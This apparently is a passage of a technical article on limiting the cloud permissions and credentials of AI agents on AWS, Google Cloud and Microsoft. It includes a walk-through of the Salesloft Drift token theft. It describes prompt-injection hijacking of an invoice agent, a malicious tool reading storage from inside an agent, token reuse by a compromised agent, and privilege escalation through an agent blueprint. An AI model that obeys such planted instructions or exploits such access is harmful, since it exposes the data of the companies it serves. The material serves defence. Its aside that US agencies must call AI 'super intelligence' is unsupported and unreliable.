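Google renamed Agent Engine to Agent Runtime on April 22, 2026, and made its per-agent identities generally available the same day, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The default roles for these identities don't cover the customer's buckets, so a new agent that uses one would not have the storage access that Unit 42 found.

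Google has not made the new identities the default, however. According to Google Cloud's setup instructions, agents still used the shared service agent by default in August 2026, and the release notes up to November 23 list no change. In each deployment method that Google Cloud documents for the new identities, the developer has to request one through a setting or a configuration file. A developer who follows an older tutorial would probably end up with the shared service agent.

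The setup instructions refer customers to a separate list of the default role's current permissions. Customers who still rely on the service agent have reason to check there whether it can read every bucket, because the new documentation and identities don't mean that Google has narrowed the default role.

Some of Google's setup steps can also widen the service agent's access. Google Cloud explains how to add roles to the default service agent when an agent needs more permissions, but every other agent that uses it gains them too. If the company follows the instructions for supplying its own container image, it grants the default service agent permission to read images across the whole project. An invoice agent that runs under the default service agent could then read the payroll agent's image, even if the company made the grant for a third agent.

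Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* explains that the platform's service agents can't read buckets or BigQuery tables in a different project unless the customer grants them extra roles. Moving the salary files to a separate project would therefore have kept them out of the default service agent's reach, provided nobody gave that agent a role there.

### What Amazon grants by default now

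Amazon now recommends the AgentCore CLI instead of the starter toolkit for new projects, but the toolkit was still available as of June 2026. AWS's guide to the toolkit describes the same automatic creation of roles. The execution policy printed in the guide is narrower than the one in Unit 42's study because it has no wildcards for memories, code interpreters or other agents, but it still covers every image repository in one region of the account. The guide doesn't state whether the toolkit now generates exactly this policy, so a customer would need to inspect the role to find out.

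Customers who switch to the AgentCore CLI still need to make this check. In June 2026, AWS warned that the policies created by the new tool also granted broad access for rapid prototyping and were unsuitable for production. By December 3, AWS had rewritten its instructions to focus on the permissions needed to deploy a project. It now explains that no single least-privilege policy would suit every project because the permissions depend on the project's resources. It still tells customers to use broad deployment permissions only for development and testing.

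The same AWS instructions include two sample execution roles for the running agent. The role for agents that run from container images can download images from every repository in the region, while the role for agents deployed directly from code cannot access image repositories. Neither role has the wildcard permissions for memories, interpreters or other agents that Unit 42 found.

Both samples still grant access beyond a single agent's own resources. They let the agent call any foundation model (a general-purpose AI model offered on the platform) and write to the logs of every AgentCore runtime in the region. If the company copied either sample unchanged, a hijacked invoice agent could add false entries to the payroll agent's logs, although it could not read existing entries. An investigator who trusted those logs might then blame the wrong agent.

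These samples are starting points for customers who write their own roles. They don't show what permissions the AgentCore CLI gives an agent by default, and the instructions don't list those permissions.

### Are broad defaults acceptable if they come with a warning?

Amazon and Google both treat broad permissions as a starting point that customers should narrow, partly because neither company can know beforehand which buckets or models a customer's agent will need. AWS notes that its ready-made policies may not achieve least privilege because they have to serve all of its customers, and Google Cloud warns that its predefined roles often contain more permissions than a customer needs. A developer briefly trying out an agent also gains little from writing a detailed policy. If the default were too narrow, the agent would fail with permission errors, and the developer might then give it administrator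 rights.

On this view, Amazon's clear warning against using the default roles in production rightly makes customers responsible for replacing them. The toolkit makes experiments easy, and the customer writes a proper role before anything important depends on the agent.

Mitigant objects that the production exposure is real for organisations that missed the warning and deployed their agents with the default permissions. This is plausible because an agent with excessive permissions works as well as one with the right permissions, so the team sees no failure that would prompt it to change the role. An agent may also become a production system gradually. For example, the accounts team might start using the trial version of the invoice agent for real invoices, without anyone deciding to redeploy it.

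Neither side has good figures. Unit 42 doesn't report how many production agents run under default roles, and both Unit 42's parent company and Mitigant sell services that are worth more if the number is high. A survey of real accounts would help settle how often warnings fail. Until there is one, the case against broad defaults rests on how easy they would have been to avoid.

Several of the wildcards look easy to avoid. Amazon could not have known which customer files an agent would need, but the toolkit created the agent's image repository and memory store, so it could have limited the role to those resources. An example in AWS's advice for production does this for images by naming the agent's repository where the default policy has a wildcard. Google's per-agent identities also start with access to the agent's own sessions and memories, which suggests that a new agent can work with narrow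 default permissions.

AWS's general guidance also recommends starting an agent's role with no permissions and adding only what each task requires. The toolkit did the reverse and left customers to work out which permissions to remove. Removing a permission is usually harder than adding one, because someone has to establish that the agent never needs it, whereas a missing permission produces an error that identifies it.

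The argument for warnings also depends on a test agent being unable to do much harm, which is true if its account or project contains nothing else of value. But Amazon's wildcards covered the whole account and Google's storage permissions covered the whole project, so a test agent placed beside production systems could reach them from the start. A provider that labels a role "for development only" is relying on customers to have separated their test and production environments, as Unit 42 recommended after its 2024 findings.

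A warning that the developer sees when creating the agent is therefore a reasonable safeguard for permissions that a provider cannot narrow in advance, but a poor substitute for narrowing the rest. The toolkit's wildcards for memories and images were avoidable mistakes because they could have been narrower. Google's shared service agent is harder to judge because some existing agents may depend on its access to storage and would stop working without it. Google has a reason to leave those agents alone for now, but it could start new agents with the narrower identity it already recommends.

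## How do you limit an identity to one deployment?

Per-deployment scoping gives each deployed agent its own identity, with permissions only on that deployment's resources. A customer can set this up without waiting for a cloud provider to change its defaults. The customer creates the identity, lists the calls the task needs, grants each call on named resources, restricts who may use the identity, adds a permission ceiling, and removes the grants when the agent is retired.

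### Create the identity first

Microsoft (2026) recommends a dedicated identity for each agent, with a named owner and a written purpose, instead of a reused service account. In its planning guidance, Microsoft counts one identity per logical agent, so ten copies of the invoice agent that share a workload can use the same identity, because they do the same job with the same data. The invoice and payroll agents need separate identities. A test copy of the invoice agent should have its own, since it has no reason to open real invoices.

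On AgentCore, an agent that did both jobs would have access to the salary files while it read a supplier's invoice. Its execution role applies to everything it does, and AWS notes that the runtime's settings cannot narrow the role for a single run.

The identity should exist before the agent handles any work. Google Cloud lets a customer create an empty runtime instance with an identity, grant that identity permissions, and then add the agent's code. This removes a common excuse for granting broad access temporarily, that the agent must start immediately and its identifier isn't known yet.

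### List the calls and name the resources

The invoice agent needs to read files in one bucket, add rows to one table and call one model. Its role must also let it download its own image and write its own logs. A developer can test this list by running the agent on sample invoices with only these permissions and checking which calls the platform refuses.

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* warns against expanding an agent's access after errors without finding out whether the access is legitimate. If the invoice agent is refused access to the payroll bucket, it may have tried to open the bucket because of a bug or a hidden instruction in a sample invoice. AWS also offers IAM Access Analyzer, a tool that drafts a policy from the calls in an account's logs. The draft would omit a file that the agent reads only at the end of the tax year if the logs don't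 cover that period, and it could include a call that the agent made but never needed.

Suppose the company started from AWS's sample role for agents that run from container images, and a developer in a hurry then added access to every storage bucket and database table. The table below compares the resulting policy with a narrower one.

| Purpose | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Read files in every bucket | Read files in the invoice bucket |
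| Enter debts | Add, change and delete rows in every table | Add rows to the table of payments due |
| Call a model | Call any foundation model | Call the one model it uses |
| Start up | Download images from every repository in the region | Download images from its own repository |
| Keep logs | Write to the logs of every AgentCore runtime in the region | Write to its own logs |
| Who may use the role | Any AgentCore resource in the account and region | The invoice agent's runtime |
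| Ceiling | None | The accounts department's resources, with an explicit denial for the payroll bucket |

The narrower policy would still contain some wildcards. In AWS's sample role, the permissions to log in to the image registry, send performance traces and publish metrics cover all resources. The registry login is fairly harmless because the agent needs a separate permission to download an image, and that permission now names one repository. A sensible general rule, from AWS's guidance on another part of AgentCore, is to use a wildcard only where the customer means every resource of that type.

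On Google Cloud, the company would make the equivalent change by granting a file-reading role on the invoice bucket instead of on the project. Google Cloud doesn't let its per-agent identities hold the older "legacy bucket" roles, so the company would have to use a newer storage role.

### The arithmetic of wildcards

Suppose the company grows to 20 agents, each with one memory store and one image repository, for 40 resources in all. If each identity can access only its own two resources, the policies allow 20 × 2 = 40 identity-resource pairs. With account-wide wildcards for memories and images, every identity can access all 40 resources, which makes 20 × 40 = 800 pairs, including 760 that no agent needs.

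In general, *n* agents with *k* resources each need *nk* pairs, while wildcards create *n*²*k*. A twenty-first agent would add two pairs under named grants but 82 under wildcards. Its own identity could use all 42 resources, and each of the 20 existing identities would gain access to its memory and its images, adding another 40 pairs. Nobody would have edited the existing agents' policies, so a review triggered by policy changes would miss their added access.

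Counting pairs of identities and resources can mislead when agents share an identity. If all 20 agents ran under one identity with access to all 40 resources, there would be only 40 pairs, the same number as under good scoping. But an attacker who hijacked any one agent could use all 40 resources, so the company should count agents rather than identities. The count also gives each pair equal weight, although access to the payroll agent's memory could matter more than all the other pairs combined.

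### Restrict who may use the identity

Narrow permissions don't help much if the wrong program can use them. On AWS, a role's trust policy determines which services and identities can take on the role. The sample policy lets AgentCore use the role for any AgentCore resource in one region of the account. AWS recommends naming the specific runtime if the customer knows it, so the customer may need to tighten the policy just after the first deployment.

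The company also has to control who can attach the role to an agent. In its starter toolkit guide, AWS lets developers attach any role whose name begins with AgentCore's standard prefix. If the payroll agent's role has that prefix, a developer who is only supposed to deploy test agents could attach the role to one of them. The company can prevent this by limiting the developer's permission to a named role, or by naming the payroll agent's runtime in the payroll role's trust policy.

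Google's ordinary service accounts need similar care, because other principals with permission can impersonate them and developers can create long-lived keys for them. Google's per-agent identities don't allow impersonation or long-lived keys.

### Add a ceiling under separate control

An agent's permissions tend to grow after launch. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad reading role because the agent's first job looks harmless. The workflow then expands to fixing the problems the agent finds, and the team grants wider access than it intended and moves on. A ceiling on the agent's permissions limits how much they can grow.

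In AWS, a permissions boundary limits the permissions a role or user can have but doesn't grant any. In an example from AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities*, a boundary limits a user named Shirley to storage, monitoring and virtual machines, and her only policy lets her create other users. She can't create users because the boundary doesn't include that action, and she can't use storage because no policy grants her access to it.

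A ceiling is most useful when the people who write the grants can't change it. In the same guide, an administrator named María lets her colleague Zhang create users only if he attaches a boundary she wrote, which he can't edit or remove. If he forgets to attach it, AWS refuses to create the user. A company's security team could likewise write one ceiling for all the accounts department's agents and let developers choose grants within it. That ceiling can be wider than the invoice agent's own grants. If it matched them exactly, the security team would have to be involved in every routine change and would probably come under pressure to loosen it.

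Google's version is the principal access boundary, which lists the resources that a set of principals is eligible to access. Google's sample confines agents to one folder, but attaches the boundary to every identity in the organisation. A company that copied the sample unchanged could lock its staff out of resources outside that folder. Google's sample denial rule also needs correcting. According to its comment, the rule stops agents from creating or deleting buckets, but the permissions it lists are for creating roles and deleting buckets.

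### Redeploy and retire

Google derives an agent's identity from the identifier of the resource that hosts it. If the company deletes the invoice agent and deploys a replacement with the same name, code and settings, Google treats the replacement as a new principal. The old grants don't apply to it, so the company has to make them again. Updating the code inside the existing instance should avoid this, because the instance keeps its identifier.

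Deleting the agent doesn't delete its grants, which stay in the policies of buckets and projects until someone removes them by hand. The company should therefore record the agent's identifier and remove its grants when it deletes the agent. Leftover grants are inactive and don't pass to the replacement, so on Google Cloud they mostly make policies harder to read.

A forgotten role on AWS may be riskier. The starter toolkit derives role names from agent names, so a new agent that reuses an old agent's name might get the old role and its accumulated permissions. Deleting the role removes the policies attached to it, but the company also has to check the policies of individual resources for grants to the role.

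Microsoft automates more of the clean-up. It removes a published agent's identity when the customer deletes the agent application in Foundry, its platform for building agents. Entra Diff, a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, describes a preview policy that notifies an agent identity's owners after 60 days of inactivity, disables the identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. The policy would disable many abandoned agents, but also one that runs only at the end of the tax year.

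### How the layers combine

As a first approximation, an identity's effective permissions are

(grants ∩ ceiling ∩ organisation's rules) − explicit denials

where ∩ means that a permission has to appear in every set. If a company has set no ceiling, that term drops out. Suppose the invoice agent's role has picked up some unnecessary grants over time:

| Bucket | Role grants access | Ceiling allows it | Organisation allows it | Explicit denial | Agent can read it |
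|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Supplier contracts | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Salary files | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Audit archive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The approximation is good enough for designing a policy, but each provider has exceptions that could open a bucket the table shows as closed.

**AWS.** According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, an agent's permissions within one account combine what its identity's policies grant with what the resource's policy grants. The policy on the contracts bucket could therefore let the invoice agent in even though its role doesn't mention that bucket. AWS (2025) explains that the permissions boundary limits a grant to the role, but a grant to a role session, meaning one temporary use of the role, works even if the boundary omits the action. The same is true of a grant to everyone with a condition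 that picks out the role. An explicit denial blocks all of these grants, and organisation-wide limits on the account still apply. The invoice agent's boundary should therefore explicitly deny access to the payroll bucket, not just leave it out.

In Google Cloud, all principals are eligible to access any resource by default, according to *Principal access boundary policies*, so without a boundary, only grants and denials determine what they can access. If Google Cloud can't evaluate a boundary that applies, it blocks access, which is safer than allowing it. But a boundary restricts only the permissions that its version covers, which Google Cloud's *Permissions that principal access boundary policies block* lists by service. One list covers every permission for Filestore, a file storage service, but only certain groups of permissions for BigQuery. A company should check the lists for the services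 that hold its sensitive data before relying on a boundary.

Roles in Microsoft Foundry restrict a caller who signs in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. Microsoft warns that a caller who uses an access key instead gets full access. If a developer left such a key in the invoice agent's code, narrowing the permissions of the agent's identity would not limit what the key can access.

### Access through another identity

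The formula covers only what an identity can do directly. Suppose the invoice agent has permission to run code in an interpreter whose own role can read the payroll bucket. If the agent sends the interpreter a program that opens a salary file, the storage service checks the permissions of the interpreter's role and returns the file. The agent's ceiling has no effect, even if it explicitly denies access to the payroll bucket, because the request comes from a different principal.

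The agent's reach is therefore its own effective permissions plus those of every identity it can use, directly or through other identities. AWS's rule that an execution role should have no more privileges than its callers also covers interpreters, so the company could give the invoice agent its own interpreter with a role no stronger than the agent's, or remove its permission to use interpreters. The company could also protect the payroll bucket itself with a rule that denies access to everyone except the payroll agent and its administrators.

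Permission to create or change identities is a more powerful form of indirect access. In AWS's example, Zhang can't use storage, but he can create a user who can. AWS notes that María, who gave him this permission, is in effect trusting him with that storage. An invoice agent doesn't need to manage identities.

On Microsoft's platform, someone can gain control of an agent identity indirectly through its blueprint, the template from which a company creates agent identities. The blueprint holds the credentials and the agent identities hold most of the permissions, so anyone who controls a blueprint can act as every agent created from it. Compass Security (2026) tested this with a compromised account that owned a blueprint. One of the blueprint's agents had permission to assign directory roles, so the researchers could use it to make the account a global administrator. Microsoft recommends a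 separate blueprint for each trust boundary, meaning each group of agents that a single compromise would affect.

### How the providers' identities compare

| | Google custom service account | Google Agent Identity | AWS execution role | Microsoft Entra Agent ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each agent | If the customer creates one for each | Yes, but the developer has to request it | If the customer creates one for each | Yes for published Foundry agents; unpublished ones in a project share one |
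| Who else could act as it | Principals with permission to impersonate it, or anyone with its key | Nobody by impersonation | Services and identities that the trust policy allows | Whoever controls the blueprint |
| Ceiling | Principal access boundary | Principal access boundary, in preview | Permissions boundary | Built-in blocks on some powerful roles and permissions |
| After deletion and redeployment | Keeps its grants if the customer reuses the account | New principal, so the customer has to grant again | Keeps its grants if the customer reuses the role | New identity with a new agent application |

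Google's Agent Identity is the strongest starting point for isolating one deployment. It has narrow permissions by default, other principals can't impersonate it, and Google ties its tokens to the agent's own certificate. It works on Agent Runtime, Gemini Enterprise and Cloud Run. Hemrajani announced in *What's new in IAM*, at Google's 2026 conference, that grants and denials for these identities were generally available, but boundaries, which limit the most an agent can access, were still in preview. A company that needs an identity that stays the same across redeployments might prefer a custom service account, provided only one agent uses it.

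AWS has the most established ceiling, but its execution role is a general-purpose role that customers have to shape for themselves.

Microsoft now lists Entra Agent ID as generally available, but its built-in blocks don't replace permission limits that the customer designs. Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions to an agent identity, and Microsoft blocked 97. The 944 it allowed included six that Compass Security considers dangerous, and some had effects similar to those of blocked permissions. Compass Security also saw no restriction on roles in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, where an agent could even become an owner of resources.

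Microsoft lets administrators grant permissions once to a blueprint, and all the blueprint's agents in the organisation can then inherit them. Compass Security found that these inherited permissions don't appear when someone inspects an agent's identity, so a reviewer would have to check the blueprint too.

An agent in Foundry gets a new identity when a developer publishes it. The shared project identity's roles don't carry over, so the company has to assign roles to the new identity. A responder on Microsoft Q&A explains why some calls to a customer's tools arrived under the agent's own identity and others under the broader project identity. A company that limits only the agent's identity should check its logs for calls from both.

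### What scoping costs

The main burden of giving 20 agents their own roles is the time people spend writing and reviewing 20 policies that each name different resources. The number of roles is rarely an obstacle, because AWS allows 1,000 in an account by default and automatically approves increases up to the maximum, which AWS (2026) raised from 5,000 to 10,000 in May.

Google lets customers reduce that work by granting common permissions, such as writing logs and calling models, to all agents in a project, and granting data access to each agent separately. A project-wide grant is reasonable for permissions that would do little harm if misused, but it also applies to every agent the company adds to the project later, so it should never cover the invoice or payroll buckets.

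A more serious objection is that deployments can break. If someone replaces the invoice agent and forgets to add the new grants, no invoices get processed until someone restores the permissions. Keeping the grants in the same deployment files as the agent would let the company reapply them automatically, though it would have to make sure the files use the new identifier.

Scoping also slows early development. AWS (2026) launched role manager on August 12 to remove this delay by creating roles automatically. AWS can't predict which calls a customer's own code will make, so it gives that code's role access to AWS services in general, but doesn't let it manage identities or account settings. It advises customers to turn role manager off and narrow these roles before production. The feature is off by default in most accounts but on in those created through AWS's new sign-up experience, according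 to *Create roles automatically with role manager*. According to AWS's AgentCore instructions, AgentCore attaches a role automatically where role manager is on, so customers should check that role before the agent handles real data.

### Would separate accounts be simpler?

The company could instead give each agent its own AWS account or Google Cloud project. With 20 agents in 20 accounts, each account would contain one identity and two resources, so account-wide wildcards would create only 20 × 1 × 2 = 40 identity-resource pairs. Four accounts with five agents each would produce 4 × 5 × 10 = 200. Separate accounts therefore limit what agents can reach when nobody has had time to narrow their policies. This is feasible at scale, since IAM Identity Center, the AWS service for managing staff access across accounts, supports 7,000 accounts by default (AWS, 2026).

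But agents often need to share resources. The invoice agent writes to a table that the payment program reads, and if the two were in different accounts, the company would have to set up access between them. For one agent to call another across accounts on AgentCore, both the other agent's runtime and its endpoint need a policy that allows the call. Each new account or project also needs its own logging, billing and network settings. And an administrator can still grant access between projects.

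Separate accounts are worth setting up where a mistake would do serious harm or where people need freedom to experiment. The payroll agent should have its own account or project. So should agents under test, which could then run with broad permissions without touching anything important. The company's other accounting agents could reasonably share an account, as long as each has its own identity and named resources, and all have a common permissions ceiling.

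## What do short-lived credentials protect against?

Short-lived credentials mainly protect against stolen copies. If an outsider copies the invoice agent's token from a log, the copy stops working when the token expires, even if nobody notices the theft. Short lifetimes help much less if an attacker controls the agent itself, because a running agent can keep requesting fresh tokens.

### Three credentials from issue to expiry

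Suppose the invoice agent's host program writes its credential to a log by mistake at 9:10 on Monday, and an outsider copies it.

Static keys have no expiry date, so a copy of one works until someone revokes the key. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, warns that these keys often sit unprotected in configuration files and logs. A static key also doesn't prove who is using it.

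If the credential is a temporary token, the platform issued it at 9:00 and it expires at 10:00. The token lists its issuer, the agent's identity and its audience, which is the service meant to accept it. A digital signature makes any change to these details detectable. The storage service checks all of this on each call and refuses the token after 10:00, by which time the host program has fetched a new one. The outsider has 50 minutes to use the copy, which works as well as the original because this is a bearer token, meaning that anyone who holds it can use it.

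A bound token also expires, but it works only with a private key held by the workload that the platform issued the token to. The log contains the token but not the key, so the copy fails immediately on the outsider's machine.

NIST and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published final guidance on tokens on September 15, 2026. *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the agencies recommend limiting access tokens to an hour, rejecting any token that doesn't specify an audience, and keeping tokens out of logs. The guidance is voluntary and covers the signed tokens that AI agents use. The one-hour limit is a compromise. The draft version, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), calls a single threshold very challenging to set and recommends that cloud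 providers let customers choose token lifetimes, with shorter ones for riskier resources.

Credential lifetimes differ among the large providers. On AWS, a role's temporary credentials last one hour by default, and customers can generally choose a lifetime between 15 minutes and 12 hours. Microsoft's Entra ID access tokens normally last 60 to 90 minutes, but a token for a managed identity, Azure's service identity for programs, can last about 24 hours. Google Cloud gives each agent identity a certificate, separate from the agent's access tokens, that is valid for 24 hours and renews automatically. The AWS and Microsoft figures are general and may not apply to their agent platforms, so customers should check the expiry time on the credentials their own agents receive.

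### How a service checks that the caller holds the key

Google bases its agent identities on SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a standard for naming workloads and proving their identity. A SPIFFE ID consists of a trust domain, such as one company's systems, and a path that identifies one workload inside it. The ID is not secret and does not by itself prove a workload's identity, so *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft standard for authenticating agents, requires a credential that cryptographically ties the ID to the agent using it.

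On Google Cloud, the process works roughly as follows:

1. When the company deploys the invoice agent, Google Cloud assigns it a SPIFFE ID and an X.509 certificate, a signed document that links the ID to a public key. The matching private key stays in the agent's environment.
2. The agent connects to a Google service through mutual TLS. In ordinary TLS, the encryption that protects most websites, only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS the agent presents one too, and signs some fresh data from the connection with its private key.
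3. The service checks the signature against the public key in the certificate. A correct signature proves that the caller holds the private key, though the key itself never crosses the network.
4. The agent requests an access token, and Google binds it to the certificate. In the usual method, the token contains a fingerprint of the certificate.
5. On each later call, the service compares the certificate on the connection with the one to which the token is bound. If they differ, it refuses the call, even if the token is genuine and hasn't expired.

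Mutual TLS proves who is at the other end of a single connection, so it works less well when a gateway sits between the agent and the service. Google adds Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) for traffic that crosses its Agent Gateway. For each request, the agent signs a short statement of the operation, destination and time, and sends it with the token. A thief who copied both could use the statement only for that request, and only until it expired soon afterward.

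Adopting SPIFFE doesn't guarantee any of this protection. One of its credential formats is a signed token that works as a bearer token, so a company still needs to check which format its agents use.

Binding also fails if an attacker copies the private key to another machine. Unit 42's researchers could not have used a bound token elsewhere, but their malicious tool could still have opened the buckets from inside the agent and returned the files instead of the token.

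### How long a stolen copy works

A stolen copy works until it expires or someone revokes it, whichever comes first. If a token has lifetime L, the thief copies it at age a, and revocation takes effect R after the theft, the thief has

min(L − a, R)

A static key never expires, so L is infinite and only R matters. If the company takes ten days to find the leaked log entry, the thief has ten days to use the key. If the thief instead copies a one-hour token ten minutes after issue, they have 50 minutes to use it, even if the company still takes ten days to find the leak.

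But 50 minutes can be long enough to copy a whole bucket. If the invoice bucket holds 12,000 files and the thief's program downloads five a second, it copies them all in 40 minutes. With a 15-minute token, the thief would have only five minutes left, enough for 1,500 files. Shorter lifetimes therefore help most when the agent can reach more data than a thief could copy before the token expires. The thief could copy a single file of bank details within a second under any of these settings.

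Many services check a token's signature and expiry time themselves, without asking the issuer whether the token is still valid. This is fast, but Galluzzo and Regenscheid explain that it means a token can't always be revoked everywhere immediately. Short lifetimes compensate for this, since a token that can't be revoked does limited damage if it expires within the hour.

Many systems also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens. The provider can stop renewals by refusing the refresh token, so it doesn't need a way to revoke every access token. But if a thief gets the refresh token, the short life of the access token offers little protection. For software that runs without a person, Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend pairing refresh tokens with compromise detection and device registration, and adding revocation and proof of possession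 where possible.

### When the compromised agent is still running

Suppose a supplier's hidden instruction takes over the invoice agent at 9:00 on Monday, and the company doesn't disable the agent's identity until 15:00 on Wednesday, 54 hours later. In that time the agent requests 54 tokens if each lasts an hour, or 216 if each lasts 15 minutes. The platform grants every request because it comes from the right workload with the right key.

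Disabling the identity stops new tokens, but a token issued just before then may work until it expires. The table compares this attack with the copy leaked at 9:10, assuming that nobody notices the leak for ten days and that services can't revoke tokens early.

| Credential | Copy leaked at 9:10 | Agent compromised for 54 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Static key | 10 days | 54 hours, if someone revokes the key |
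| 12-hour token | 11 hours 50 minutes | Up to 66 hours |
| One-hour token | 50 minutes | Up to 55 hours |
| 15-minute token | 5 minutes | Up to 54 hours 15 minutes |
| Bound one-hour token | None without the private key | Up to 55 hours |

Replacing 12-hour tokens with 15-minute ones shortens the times in the right-hand column by at most 11 hours and 45 minutes. Noticing the attack a day earlier would shorten them by 24 hours. For a compromised agent, the company should therefore focus on detection and on a quick way to shut the identity down.

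If the platform checks permissions on every call, the last token can be blocked before it expires. On AWS, an explicit deny attached to the agent's role can do this. Restarting the agent is a weaker response because the new session gets new tokens, and if the malicious invoice is still in the bucket, the agent may read it again.

Detection is difficult because the agent's calls come from the expected place with valid credentials. Kovalsky, who works for the security company Netskope, points out that many organisations base their continuous checks on human signals, such as location and the state of a laptop. An agent signs in once and works through its session without triggering another check. Netskope sells monitoring, but the observation fits the invoice agent well, since its location never changes. A sudden jump in the number of files it reads would be a better signal.

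Short lifetimes don't help much against forged tokens either. Each provider signs tokens with its own key, and an attacker who steals that key can make new tokens at will. In a case Mascellino describes, foreign attackers used a consumer signing key exposed by mistake to forge tokens and take more than 60,000 emails from one government agency. The final guidance recommends replacing signing keys at least every 90 days in high-impact systems and within a year elsewhere. Customers can't replace these keys themselves, but they can ask how often the provider does.

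### Credential brokers

An agent often needs secrets for services outside its own cloud, such as a key for project-tracking software. A credential broker stores these secrets. The agent sends the broker a request under its own identity. The broker checks that the agent may use that service, attaches the secret, calls the service and returns the answer. The secret never enters the agent's environment, so neither prompt injection nor malicious code can copy it from there.

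Not all products with this name keep the raw credential from the agent. Google describes its auth manager as both a vault and a broker. In the basic arrangement, the agent authenticates with its SPIFFE ID and retrieves the key or token it needs, so the secret reaches the agent. When a customer combines Agent Identity with Agent Gateway and Gemini Enterprise, the auth manager encrypts users' credentials and the gateway decrypts them, so the agent never receives the raw credential. A company that wants this protection should check which arrangement it has.

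Brokers also remove a reason for agents to ask people for passwords. NIST warns that an agent can obtain a user's credentials by asking for more information, then impersonate that user. Google's auth manager opens its own window for sign-in and consent, so the clerk doesn't type a password into the conversation.

A hijacked agent can still do anything the broker allows it to do. If the invoice agent can read and delete tickets through the broker, the attacker can too, without ever seeing the key. The broker then becomes a confused deputy, with the agent as the untrusted caller. The company should limit which operations the broker accepts from each agent and how often, and should give the stored key only the permissions those operations need.

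A broker does make clean-up easier. The company can cut off the agent in one place without replacing the outside key, which the attacker never had. But the broker is also a valuable target, because it holds secrets for many agents and sometimes for many customers.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams, made by Salesloft. Its customers connected it to Salesforce, where they keep records of their own clients, and Drift held an OAuth token for each connection.

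According to Salesloft, as reported in SecurityWeek, attackers had access to its GitHub account from March to June 2025. They then entered Drift's AWS environment and took customers' tokens, including refresh tokens as well as access tokens. Google's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations, and that the attackers used the tokens to access customers' Salesforce data from as early as August 8 until at least August 18. On August 28, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) added that other integrations were affected, and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

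According to Salesloft, the attackers took the tokens from Drift's own cloud environment, which contradicts Kovalsky's claim that nobody had to breach Drift itself. Customers could do everything right in their own systems and still lose data. CyberScoop reported after Salesloft's September update that the company had not explained how the attackers got into its GitHub account.

Shorter-lived access tokens alone would have changed little. The attackers were active for about 240 hours, and they could have used a refresh token to keep renewing a one-hour access token throughout that time. Short-lived refresh tokens would have helped more, unless the attackers could return to Drift's environment for new ones. Binding the tokens to private keys would have stopped them from working on other machines, but the attackers were already inside the environment where Drift would probably have kept those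 keys.

Credential lifetime mattered more for the secrets the attackers found in the data. *Google warns UNC6395 stole data via Salesforce integrations* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that they took AWS keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. A thief can use a static AWS key found in a customer record to get into another system, whereas an expired one-hour token in the same record would have been useless.

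Narrower scopes would have reduced the loss at each organisation, but not the number of organisations affected. Kovalsky says the tokens carried broad access that people rarely reviewed. If a customer used Drift only to look up contacts and record new sales enquiries, a token limited to those records could not have exposed the customer's support files or any passwords in them.

Earlier revocation would have limited the number of victims and the loss at each. Salesforce and Salesloft eventually revoked Drift's access and removed it from Salesforce's app marketplace. If they had done so at the end of August 9, the attackers would have had access for about two days instead of at least ten. But someone would have had to notice the theft by then, and revocation couldn't recover files already copied or cancel the AWS keys inside them, which each customer had to replace. Revocation was also disruptive,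 because the connection between Salesforce and Salesloft wasn't restored until September 7.

A company that uses an outside agent should ask the vendor for narrow scopes and bound tokens, and know how to revoke the connection from its own side. It should also keep passwords and keys out of the records the agent can read.

### NIST's project on agent identity

In February 2026, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper by Booth and colleagues whose questions include how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys. The proposed project would focus on agents inside enterprises and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

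The centre has since released a summary of the comments on a new resource hub. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments", with feedback accepted on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies must now use for AI.) On October 27, NIST published ten design principles, which Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises. They include giving each agent its own accountable identity and keeping its access minimal, temporary and revocable. NIST plans demonstrations with commercial products and then a practice guide with example designs. It acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

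The basic standards for short-lived and bound credentials are settled. Most of the unfinished work is on passing authority between systems and revoking it before it expires.

| Standard | What it does for an agent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | Issues tokens with limited powers | Settled |
| SPIFFE | Names a workload and defines credentials that prove the name | Settled |
| Mutual TLS and DPoP | Prove that the caller holds a private key | Settled |
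| Rich Authorization Requests | Let a program request a specific action instead of a broad scope | Settled |
| OAuth 2.1 | Updates and consolidates OAuth 2.0 | Draft in February 2026 |
| WIMSE | Carries workload identities across different systems | Emerging |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Uses a company's sign-in system to obtain tokens for other applications | Emerging |
| Transaction Tokens | Carry the limits of a request along a chain of services | Emerging |
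| Token Status List and Global Revocation | Help services learn that a token is no longer valid | Drafts in December 2025 |

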